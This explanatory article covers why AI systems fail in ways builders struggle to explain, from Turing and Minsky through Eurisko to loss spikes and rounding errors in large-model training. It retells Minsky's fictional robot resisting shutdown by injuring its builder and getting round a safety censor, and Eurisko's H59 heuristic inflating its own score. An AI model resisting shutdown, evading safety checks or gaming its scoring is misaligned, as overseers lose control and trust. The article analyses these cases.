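# Unexplained failures in AI systems and whether they can be anticipated

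## The prediction that AI systems would fail in ways their builders could not follow

An AI system fails when it stops doing what its builders or users require. Many failures have ordinary causes, such as a full disk or a wrong setting, but sometimes the builders can see that something has gone wrong and can't explain why. Computer scientists and novelists have predicted since at least 1950 that people who built learning machines would face such failures. Whether they were right matters to anyone who runs an AI system, because a failure nobody can explain calls for different precautions from one an engineer can trace and repair.

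Most AI systems in use today rely on neural networks. A neural network is, in essence, a great deal of arithmetic. It turns its input, say a sentence or a photograph, into numbers, combines these with a second set of numbers, the weights, and turns the result into an output. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody types them in. Programmers write a training procedure, which usually starts from random weights and feeds the network examples. After each batch of examples the procedure computes the loss, a number that measures the network's error, and changes every weight a little in whichever direction lowers it. For a single weight w the simplest version of the rule is

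new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η is a small step size that the programmers choose. A training run repeats this correction thousands or millions of times.

PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, a web page from a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes such models as "grown, not programmed", and as a description of the weights that is fair. It has an awkward consequence for anyone hunting a fault. When a payroll program prints the wrong total, some line of code is usually wrong, and a programmer can find the line and change it. When a network gives a wrong answer, the code that does the arithmetic has usually worked perfectly. The answer comes from the weights, all of them together, and behind the weights from the examples and the training procedure. (Ordinary code still surrounds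 every network, and that code has ordinary bugs.)

AI systems fail differently in training than in use. During training the weights keep changing, and the loss may suddenly jump, then either come back down or ruin the run. Engineers guard against this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the network's state that they can restart from. In use the weights usually stay fixed, and the failures are bad answers, stalls, or agents (models that use tools over many steps to complete a task) losing track of what they were doing.

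Engineers also distinguish a fault, which is the defect or condition that causes a failure, from the failure itself, which is an event. A damaged memory chip may sit in a computer for months before a calculation uses the damaged cell and a failure occurs. A breakdown is a failure from which the system does not recover by itself.

People who say that AI fails mysteriously may mean that nobody predicted a failure, that nobody has explained it yet, or that nobody ever could. These claims need very different evidence. The first is about the past. The second is about the current state of an investigation and may be false by next week. The third covers every possible investigation, so only an argument for impossibility could establish it. People can also explain, predict or cope with an event without being able to do all three. Seismologists cannot give the date of an earthquake, but they can explain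 it well afterwards. A life insurer can predict fairly accurately how many of its customers will die next year without knowing why any one of them will. A hospital with a spare generator can get through a power cut that nobody there foresaw or understands. The PauseAI page's opening sentence presents failing to understand AI models, failing to predict their abilities and failing to control them as a single complaint.

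### From Turing to the AI that halts

Nobody has established who first made the prediction, and the people who made it did not all predict the same thing. Turing (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, contains a clear early version. Alan Turing proposed that researchers write a program to imitate a child's mind and then teach it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He thought the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing thus separated prediction from understanding, and expected to lose more understanding than predictive ability. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and gets it only with a struggle.

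Turing said little about breakdowns, but he distinguished two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when people attach a meaning to the output, as when a machine types a false sentence. A machine that generalises from experience will occasionally make errors of conclusion even if every circuit works. Many of the failures of modern networks are of this kind. Turing also did not think the teacher would be completely ignorant. He allowed that an experimenter improving one child machine after another might "trace a cause for some weakness" and think of a change to remove it.

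Turing also wrote that machines often surprised him, which he put down to his own hurried and slipshod calculations. He thought people were wrong to assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees all its consequences. His best example was a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. He could have worked out any reply himself by following the program's instructions, so the example shows that a program's behaviour can baffle observers even when a complete explanation exists.

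In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), engineers grow artificial brains whose precise details "would never be known", and would in any case be millions of times too complex for a person to understand (the passage is reproduced in Wikipedia's *Marvin Minsky*). This goes further than the claim that the teacher will often be ignorant, because it rules out anyone ever understanding how these brains work.

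Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out in much more detail how a thinking machine might break down. He did so in *The Turing Option*, a novel he wrote with the science fiction author Harry Harrison. Minsky (1992) consists of two chapters left out of the book because Harrison and the publisher's editor thought they slowed the story. The chapters are about how to keep a robot from going insane.

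The hero, Brian Delaney, has built a robot called Robin. When Brian tells it to fetch a few sheets of paper, Robin decides on 99. Brian examines the program and finds that its procedure for approximation can repeat without limit (4 is close to 5, 5 is nearly 6), and that it stopped at 99 only because an example described a hundred things as "many". When he forbids the program to repeat itself, Robin cannot cross the room because each step has to differ from the last. Later he adds a manager program that learns priorities. It gives itself the highest priority, and Robin stalls in the middle of a chess game. Brian then limits every manager to one per cent of the running time, but the priority manager makes 99 copies of itself, each with its own one per cent.

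The failures then become dangerous. Robin cuts Brian's arm when he reaches for the off switch, because switching off would interrupt the chess. Brian installs a censor to block harmful acts, but Robin gets round it by first welding a metal plate over the switch and then wiring the switch to a high voltage. The censor no longer recognises the voltage as a hazard because the plate blocks access to the switch. With a cleverer censor, Robin wrecks the laboratory by removing everything that could hurt anyone. Finally, Robin erases all its own files because it cannot prove that they would never cause anyone pain.

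Brian diagnoses nearly all of these failures, usually within minutes, from a "backtrace" of what the program did. An exception is the wrecked laboratory, where the backtrace is too complicated for him. But his complaint to the psychiatrist he consults is that whatever he fixes, something else goes wrong.

The scene closest to the prediction comes after Brian has given Robin programs that invent further programs. Two days later, Robin stops in mid-sentence. Brian searches for a long time and finds nothing wrong in the parts he understands, which he estimates are "maybe ten percent" of the whole. He is about to erase the memory and reload Friday's backup, which would probably have got Robin working again without explaining the failure, when Robin hesitantly tells him the cause. It had moved its list of active goals into memory that it could not alter, to keep further learning from changing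 them, and so it had nothing left to do. The failure goes unexplained for only about a page, even though the story is about losing track of a machine.

Minsky invented these failures, so they are not evidence about real machines. The robot he imagined is also a collection of managers with readable records, which is quite unlike a network of learned weights. The chapters do give a reason to expect trouble, which is that once enough parts of a system affect one another, each repair changes the conditions under which the other parts work. They also include a remark that sounds like the prediction itself, in which Turing tells friends about future machines that "I suppose we shan't know how they do it". The quotation is indirect, since a character in the novel takes it from a biography by Turing's mother, who had overheard the conversation.

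The version nearest to present worries about AI safety comes from Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue of the ways in which AI might end civilisation. Among wars between AIs and swarms of military drones it lists "AI halting". A very advanced system, by then in charge of much of the world, stops, and everything it controls stops with it. Radioactive decay might flip a bit in the description of the system's goal. The first programmers might have left a bug that shows itself only at a late stage. A system that rewrites its own code may add bugs with every version. Or it may reason its way to a standstill, by concluding that no observation can prove any goal correct and that its own goals are therefore arbitrary. (Minsky's Robin runs into the same difficulty. It can justify a goal only by a higher goal,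 and the chain runs out.)

Turchin and Denkenberger place halting mostly at the end of their timeline, after a single AI has taken over the Earth, and call it "a low-probability event". They also hope that such a system would find ways to recover from most bugs, so they are not predicting that AI systems will generally stop working for unknown reasons. They add a set of arguments to what earlier writers said, and two of these, about the halting problem and the number of internal states, are common in discussions of unpredictable machines.

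### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, with a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no single method can do this correctly for every program. Suppose there were a program H that took any program P and any input, and always determined correctly, in a finite time, whether P would stop on that input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D loops forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D receives its own text, it therefore loops if H answers that D stops, and stops if H answers that D loops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

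The halting theorem shows that every method for predicting whether programs halt fails on some program. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from it that, because any AI is a computer program, nobody, including its creators and the AI itself, can predict whether or when it will halt. That would follow only if every method failed on the same program, the AI, which the theorem does not show. Anyone can see, for example, that a program that prints the numbers from one to ten and then exits will halt. Turing noted in 1950 that a question one machine cannot answer may be answerable by another.

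A stronger result applies to any consistent set of axioms that is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic and that a computer can list. For any such set, there are particular programs that never stop, although the axioms cannot prove this. The standard example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms. But logicians construct these programs to have this property, and it would take a further argument to show that the axioms also cannot settle whether a practical AI system stops.

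The theorem also concerns a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. Without outside input or a source of randomness, it must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same steps forever. So for real computers, a method could in principle determine whether the machine will stop. In practice 2ⁿ is far too many steps to wait for, but that problem of size is unrelated to Turing's proof.

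Engineers mostly avoid the question by limiting how long a program can run. A typical language model performs a limited amount of arithmetic for each fragment of text it produces, and the surrounding software can stop it after a fixed number of fragments or seconds. This guarantees that the program stops, but not that it has finished. Like any time limit, it also does not show whether the program was stuck or only slow.

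### Too many states and too many connections

The argument from size is better. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the number of possible internal states grows combinatorially with a system's complexity, so testing becomes difficult and later intractable. Three hundred bits of memory already allow 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever test every state of a large network.

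Testers can use samples to estimate how often a system fails without checking every internal state, which nobody has done even for a laptop. Suppose they draw 3,000 cases at random from those the system will meet in use, and it handles all of them. If the system really failed once in a thousand cases, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about five per cent, so they can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is lower. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of internal states, but the estimate is reliable only if the sample resembles later use. Testers often go wrong here, because next month's users or an attacker may send something quite different. The sample also doesn't show which case will fail, or why.

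Another worry is that parts that work well separately may fail together. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that in a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, several small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another so quickly and with so little slack that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they happen often.

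Robin could illustrate this prediction. The one per cent limit and the manager that learns priorities were each sensible ideas, but together they produced 99 copies of the manager. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise expect bugs that are more complex than a coding error and that come from "interaction between various parts of the system".

Perrow's theory supports only half of the prediction. It gives a reason to expect accidents that nobody foresees in detail, but not accidents that nobody can explain afterwards, and his own book explains many accidents. The theory also fits some AI systems better than others. A cluster of thousands of processors has parts in Perrow's sense, and so does an agent that calls several outside tools. But the weights inside a single network were not designed to work as separate components, and it is hard to say what loose coupling between them would look like.

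### Whether a neural network can have a theory

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues for the "unexplainability" of AI, meaning that for some decisions of an intelligent system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. A completely accurate account of what a large network did would have to include every weight that made a difference, and nobody could understand a list of billions of numbers. A shorter account would be less accurate because it leaves things out. Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot foresee every step a more intelligent system will take, since if they could, they would be as intelligent as it is.

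The dilemma is real, but it applies to everything. A report that attributes a plane crash to a cracked bolt omits nearly all the physics of the aircraft, yet the airline can still use it to decide which bolts to inspect. Someone who wants to explain a failure needs to find the fault, meaning the condition without which the failure would not have happened, and needs some assurance that removing it will prevent a recurrence. Some failures of a network may not have such a compact cause, so researchers have to check case by case. A wrong answer might depend a little on each of a million weights and on nothing in particular, and Yampolskiy would be right about such a failure. The definition does not establish how common these failures are. Predicting that a more intelligent system will fail means predicting a result, and a weak chess player who cannot predict a champion's moves can still predict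 with great confidence who will win.

In *AI and World Models* (2026), Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute in California reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. He argues that engineers can infer very little from ten successful tests alone about how a device will behave in the thousands of situations it will meet. Tests are useful because they support a theory of the device, which then covers the situations that nobody tested. A theory deserves belief when it is simple compared with the data it accounts for. Worden would measure both the theory and the data in bits of information, and he calls the comparison a "Bayesian balance".

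He then imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests. In Worden's view, the only possible theory of this program is the table itself, so the tests show only that it works for those 120 cases. He thinks the same is true of neural networks. A theory of a network would be a catalogue of its weights, which could be used only by running the network, and an arbitrarily small change in the input might change the output completely. Further training only makes the theory more complicated. According to Worden, it is "literally not possible" for even better engineers or a superintelligence to construct a tractable theory of the device.

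The multiplication table shows where the argument goes too far. Suppose testers pick 3,000 pairs of numbers at random from those that users will enter, and the table gets every one right. Worden is correct that the testers still cannot vouch for any particular pair outside the sample, but they can say that wrong entries will make up a very small share of what users meet. He considers a statistical reply in a footnote and answers that the table's prior probability of being a correct multiplier might be so small that no finite number of successes would bring it near one. That answer concerns whether the table is right everywhere, whereas most operators would settle for knowing how often it is wrong.

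Worden also stipulates that nobody knows where the table came from, whereas the builders of a network know how they trained it and on what. If a network correctly answers far more new questions than its weights could store individually, then by Worden's own Bayesian balance it must be using something simpler than a catalogue of answers. A system with a long exact description can also have a short approximate one. The exact state of the air in a room is a list of positions and velocities for roughly 10²⁷ molecules, but the gas law predicts the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, look for regularities of this kind. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved general properties of networks meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, although Worden says no deduction can reach such properties.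 Those networks had only a few hundred units each, so the result does not show that anyone can do the same for a large language model, but it suggests that the obstacle is size rather than something about learned weights as such.

Worden himself concedes much of his case. He allows that a network can form part of a safe system if some outer device can veto its outputs, because engineers can then have a theory of the whole. One of his examples is a self-driving taxi that has better expected safety than human drivers and that nobody can sabotage. To show that a taxi is safer than human drivers, somebody has to test it on a sample of journeys and extrapolate to the rest. Worden could reply that the extrapolation concerns the whole taxi, including its guardrails, but the same statistics would work for the network alone. His remaining point is narrower, but serious for anyone who has to certify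 such a system. Passing tests does not guarantee what a large network will do with a particular input that nobody has tried.

### Eurisko, where the builder found the cause

*EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, describes an actual case of a program rewriting its own rules. Lenat had been developing the program, Eurisko, since 1976. It worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operator has often succeeded, try to generalise it". It could invent, test and score new heuristics, and because the heuristics were data inside the program, it could apply them to one another. Eurisko became known for designing fleets that won a war-game tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982.

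The project grew out of the failure of Lenat's previous program, AM, which rediscovered a good deal of elementary mathematics but then found few good new concepts. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account based partly on interviews, reports that after the first 200 discoveries the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat suspected that the heuristics he had written for set theory were inadequate for arithmetic and number theory, which AM had moved on to. He tested this by adding new heuristics, but the share rose only slightly. The obvious remedy was to have the program discover its own heuristics, but this proved much harder than he expected, and it took him years to see why. AM worked by making small changes to pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp has close ties to mathematics, small changes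 to a useful mathematical idea often produced another useful one, but the same changes to a useful heuristic almost always produced a useless one.

Eurisko's strangest failure involved H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced for itself. Its score quickly reached 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not at first see why it was so valuable. When he monitored it, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high score, H59 listed itself as one of the discoverers. The scoring system gave credit to the listed discoverers, so this raised H59's own score. Johnson writes that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat", but the facts don't require that description.

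Nobody had predicted H59, and for a time nobody could explain it. Once Lenat could, he still had to prevent a repetition, which was harder because Eurisko's rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify. A second odd rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. It needed no repair because it was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first.

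Turchin and Denkenberger cite Eurisko as a precedent for fatal breakdown, and write that a self-replicating rule "killed" it. Lenat's account does not support this, because the rule, H59, assigned credit to itself but did not copy itself. In the same paper that reports the rule, Lenat looks forward to entering the program in the next tournament, in July 1983.

Eurisko also had a practical way to deal with programs that do not stop. According to Johnson, mutant heuristics sometimes appeared that did little except trigger themselves again, creating an endless loop. But Eurisko recorded the average time and memory that each of its functions used, and how much these varied. Lenat reports that it could use these figures to detect when it was in danger of an infinite loop, even a subtle one with no obvious circularity in the code. A check like this will miss some loops and interrupt some calculations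 that would have finished, but it does not require solving the halting problem.

So a builder can lose track of a program that changes itself, meet a failure that he does not understand, and still find the cause. Builders of neural networks may not be able to do the same, because Lenat had made Eurisko easy to inspect. Every rule had a name, a score and a label that recorded what had created it and when. He also read through the results after every twelve hours or so of running time and removed rules that he thought were bad. Lenat believed that Eurisko could usually change a piece of its code and get something meaningful because most of the code was in small pieces with a known purpose. Changes to large, opaque pieces of code almost never worked, and whenever the program tried to modify its own control code, it introduced bugs. A trained network is much more like those large, opaque pieces.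 It has no rule like H59 that an investigator can read, so if a similar habit forms in its weights, the investigator has to start with the behaviour and several billion unlabelled numbers.

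## Training runs that diverge

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. In 2022, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google reported that the loss of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, jumped on roughly 20 occasions during training. Engineers call such a jump a loss spike, and say a run has diverged if its loss never comes back down.

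According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, the PaLM team responded to loss spikes by rolling back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipping the batch of text that had triggered it. When the team fed the same batches to the network from other checkpoints, the spikes did not recur. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) set out to extend this finding in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. A batch apparently did harm only when the network was in a particular state, and the rollbacks let the team finish training PaLM without having to know what that state was.

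*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on training the 300-billion-weight model Ling, also attributes most spikes to an interaction between the data and the state of the optimizer. The optimizer is the procedure that turns the gradient, the list of rates ∂L/∂w for each weight, into weight changes. When Ling's training software detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the same text back into later batches. The team still found spikes hard to eliminate completely.

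Chen and colleagues deliberately produced fast spikes in a small model with 162 million weights by setting the learning rate (the step size η) unusually high. They then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations away from recent values and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but new spikes followed a few steps later. At the peak of one spike, the network's worst prediction on text set aside for testing came after "The Command", where the next token was "ery", completing the word "Commandery". The network gave an enormous score to "ible" instead, and its loss on that token was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and changed nothing else, the loss on the same token fell to 12.7. The sentence was normal, but the network had reached a state in which an ordinary word could trigger an extreme error, so filtering the data would only have delayed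 the spikes.

These fast spikes largely went away after a small change to the architecture. The networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size. In five matched pairs of runs, the networks whose normalization layers had no weights of their own all spiked, while those whose layers could learn a scale all trained smoothly. But a slower kind of failure remained, which Chen and colleagues call a "time-bomb" spike. The run looks healthy for most of its length, then the loss starts rising and never recovers.

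### Why the scores drift

The explanation of time bombs starts in the network's last layer, the output layer. It receives a list of numbers h from the rest of the network and computes a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in these experiments. Each token has its own row of weights, and its score is the sum of those weights multiplied by the numbers in h. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

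pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss on one prediction is −log p for the token that came next. Its rate of change with respect to the score zᵢ is pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The probabilities and the y's each add up to 1, so these rates add up to zero across the vocabulary. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the rates are −0.5, +0.4 and +0.1. The gradients for the weights that produce the scores are these rates multiplied by entries of h, so they also add up to zero across the vocabulary. Under the simple update rule, each step therefore leaves the average of the tokens' weights unchanged.

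Most builders of large models do not use the simple rule. They use an optimizer called Adam, or its close relative AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient. Its rule is, in essence,

new w = old w − η × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives larger relative steps to weights whose gradients are usually small, which helps the network learn about rare words. It also upsets the balance. Suppose the three gradients above are −0.5, +0.4 and +0.1, and that √v happens to match the size of each. After the division they become −1, +1 and +1, which add up to 1, and the average weight falls by a third of the step size. Because some tokens are far more common than others, v differs strongly across the vocabulary, and the small imbalances can accumulate in one direction over a long run.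 Felix and Tobias Stollenwerk had already traced the drift to Adam in 2025. What nobody had explained was why it should matter.

In exact arithmetic, a drift in the average row of weights shouldn't change the model's predictions. The drift adds the same amount c to every score. Since exp(zᵢ + c) = exp(c) × exp(zᵢ), the factor exp(c) appears in both the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. The probabilities stay the same whatever the value of c, and so do the gradients that flow back into the rest of the network.

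### What rounding does to a shifted score

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. This format stores larger scores more coarsely, because neighbouring numbers between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. Between 1 and 2 the gap is about 0.008, between 256 and 512 it is 2, and between 1,024 and 2,048 it is 8.

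If two tokens have scores of 2 and 3, the softmax gives the second a probability of 0.73. If both scores drift up by 256, to 258 and 259, the probability should not change, but bfloat16 cannot represent 259. That number is halfway between 258 and 260, the nearest values bfloat16 can represent, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last stored binary digit is zero, which is 260. The gap between the scores doubles, and the second token's probability rises to 0.88. If the scores drift up by one more, both are stored as 260 and each token gets a probability of 0.5.

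| Shift | Exact scores | Scores in bfloat16 | Probability of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 258 and 259 | 258 and 260 | 0.88 |
| 257 | 259 and 260 | 260 and 260 | 0.50 |

Softmax programs usually subtract the largest score from the others before computing the exponentials. This keeps the numbers manageable, but it cannot recover a difference between scores that was lost when they were stored. The damage depends on the ratio of the average score to the spread between scores, and Chen and colleagues found that the relative rounding error rose with this ratio.

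To test whether rounding causes the failures, they trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times as much text as the standard rule of thumb recommends for that size. They varied only the precision of the output layer, using three settings. FP32 stored and calculated everything in that layer in 32 bits. "Mixed" precision, the normal practice for large models, stored the weights in 32 bits but calculated in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. "True" bfloat16 also stored the weights and Adam's averages in 16 bits. They counted a run as a time bomb if, in its second half, three evaluations in a row were at least 0.01 worse than the best so far.

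| Peak learning rate | FP32 | Mixed | True bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 5 failed |
| 0.003 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | not tested | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, every bfloat16 run failed and no FP32 run did. The scores also grew in the FP32 runs, but without the coarse rounding the growth did no harm, at least during these runs. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the precision and the failures went away.

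It is less clear how the rounding error then drives the loss up, but more than one rounding error seems to contribute. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the usual loss calculation with a corrected version from Jonathan Barron and colleagues, which removes a different rounding error in the gradients. All five runs in true bfloat16 still failed, but later. None of the mixed-precision runs failed before the end of training, although the scores and their rounding error kept growing.

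Several remedies worked. The z-loss, which the PaLM team introduced, adds λ(log Z)² to the loss, where Z = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and λ = 0.0001, to penalize scores that drift away from zero. Centering subtracts the average row from every token's weights after each step. Chen and colleagues propose training the output layer using SGD with momentum, which moves each weight along a running average of its gradients without dividing by √v, so the gradients keep adding up to zero. In mixed precision, each of these three remedies prevented time bombs in all five runs and kept the rounding error small. Calculating the output layer in FP32 also works, but it is slow and doubles the memory the scores use.

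Models with 404 million weights, trained on 96 billion tokens, behaved in much the same way. At the highest learning rate in that set, SGD with momentum was stable while every version of AdamW failed, including those with centering or the z-loss. But in true bfloat16, the small models learned more slowly using SGD with momentum and finished with a noticeably higher loss.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used higher learning rates than normal to provoke the failures, and that the findings may not fully transfer to larger models in more natural conditions. The lowest rate at which any of the small models failed was 0.003. Developers typically train large models at far lower rates, partly because larger models need smaller steps.

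### Spikes in full-size runs

Companies seldom publish their training logs, but the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released the logs of *K2-V2* (2025), a model with 70 billion weights, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models. The largest of these six has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token.

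Both reports compare the current loss with the median loss over roughly the last one per cent of the run. They count a spike when the current loss is above that median by more than 5 times the typical fluctuation. K2-Horizon also counts spikes on stretches of training that the team later discarded by going back to a checkpoint. It uses "rollback" only for a return of more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints.

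| K2-Horizon model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
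| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The model with 7 billion weights had 509 spikes and the one with 32 billion had 105, though both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens in the same order. Size therefore does not explain the pattern, and neither can the data alone. The models also differed in learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. The PaLM team likewise found that a batch could trigger a spike from one checkpoint and not another.

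Most spikes did no lasting damage. In phase 1 of the largest model, half of the spikes on the final trajectory lasted four steps or fewer. Engineers therefore try to react only to spikes that persist. *Every FLOP Counts* calls these wide spikes and reports that they can lower a model's test results almost to the level of guessing. K2-Horizon's monitoring program checked the loss every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and passed 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike.

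Restarting usually worked, but not near step 199,540 of phase 1. The loss jumped there from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run went back to its checkpoint at step 199,500. It resumed ten times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked again within the next few steps. The team then rolled back much further, to step 196,000, and the run passed the bad stretch without a spike. It had trouble again near step 200,520, where it resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

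The team deliberately let the monitor restart from the same checkpoint indefinitely, so that an engineer would notice the repeated failures and suspect the checkpoint itself. This is a sensible inference because if a run keeps failing from one checkpoint but succeeds from an earlier one, something is probably already wrong at the later checkpoint, even though the loss there looks normal. An engineer can use this inference to decide what to do without knowing what is wrong.

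Rollbacks discard completed training. The deepest one in the largest model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, and the deepest in the 7-billion-parameter model discarded two per cent of the whole run. A rollback also needs a checkpoint saved before the problem began, so a failure that begins long before it shows would waste a lot of training.

### Random text in the training data

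The comparisons between K2-Horizon models show that data alone do not determine when a run spikes, but bad data can still make failure more likely. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding random tokens to clean text and training models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. It studied lasting divergence rather than brief spikes, and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

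They repeated every setting 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and other random choices. None of the runs on clean text diverged. Among models with 540 million weights, none diverged when random tokens made up 30 per cent of the text, and all 20 diverged at 70 per cent. In between, only some did. Two of four runs of a larger model diverged with 15 per cent noise, though the four differed only in their seeds. The researchers could estimate the risk in a given setting but could not predict which run would fail.

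The kind of noise mattered a great deal. Random tokens drawn from a set of five did more harm than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, and inserting them between the real words did more harm than overwriting those words. The five tokens did about as much harm whether they were common or never appeared in the clean text. Deeper networks diverged more easily than wide ones. A network with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15 per cent of runs even when only 5 per cent of the text was noise.

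These findings conflict with a 2025 study by Jinghan Ru and colleagues, who reported that random noise raised the loss only modestly and caused no spikes or divergence. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of noise, since Ru and colleagues drew their tokens from the full vocabulary, which was the mildest option in the newer experiments. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the observation that real junk text on the web, such as long strings of hexadecimal digits, uses only a few different characters. But the noise in both studies was artificial, and few developers would knowingly train on text that is half random. The experiments therefore show that noise can cause divergence, but not how often it does so in practice.

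Zhang and colleagues also measured attention scores inside the networks. Attention layers score every earlier token for its relevance to the current one and pass the scores through a softmax. If one score becomes very large, the layer attends only to that token, which can destabilise training. The researchers compared runs that failed because of noise with runs on clean text that failed because the learning rate was too high. After 1,000 steps, the maximum score was above about 1,800 in settings where noise made some runs diverge, and above about 4,000 in settings where a high learning rate did. A failed run with a maximum score between these values probably had a problem with its data.

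The best remedy was to clean the data. Where that was impossible, QK-layernorm, which rescales the vectors used to compute attention scores, eliminated every divergence, including those at 70 per cent noise. Chen and colleagues already used this technique in all their runs, and time bombs still occurred. Attention scores and output scores can evidently become unstable independently, so stabilising one does not protect a run against instability in the other.

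### Which signals give warning

The loss is a poor warning of its own collapse. In a time bomb it looks normal until late in the run, and near K2-Horizon's step 199,500 it looked normal until about 40 steps later. It can also miss damage altogether. Partway through a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion K2-Horizon model suddenly lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and about 15 on a mathematics test. The loss showed no spike. Both results had recovered by the next checkpoint that the team evaluated, and anyone watching only the loss would never have known. (A network can also gradually stop learning without any spike, which researchers call loss of plasticity.)

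Engineers commonly watch the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. The K2-Horizon team tested how well it predicts spikes. They modelled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. In the last ten steps before a spike, each standard deviation of increase in the norm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in phase 1 and by 1.8 in phase 2. Between 11 and 100 steps before a spike, an increase had no measurable effect. The team thinks the late rise may already be part of the spike rather than a warning of it.

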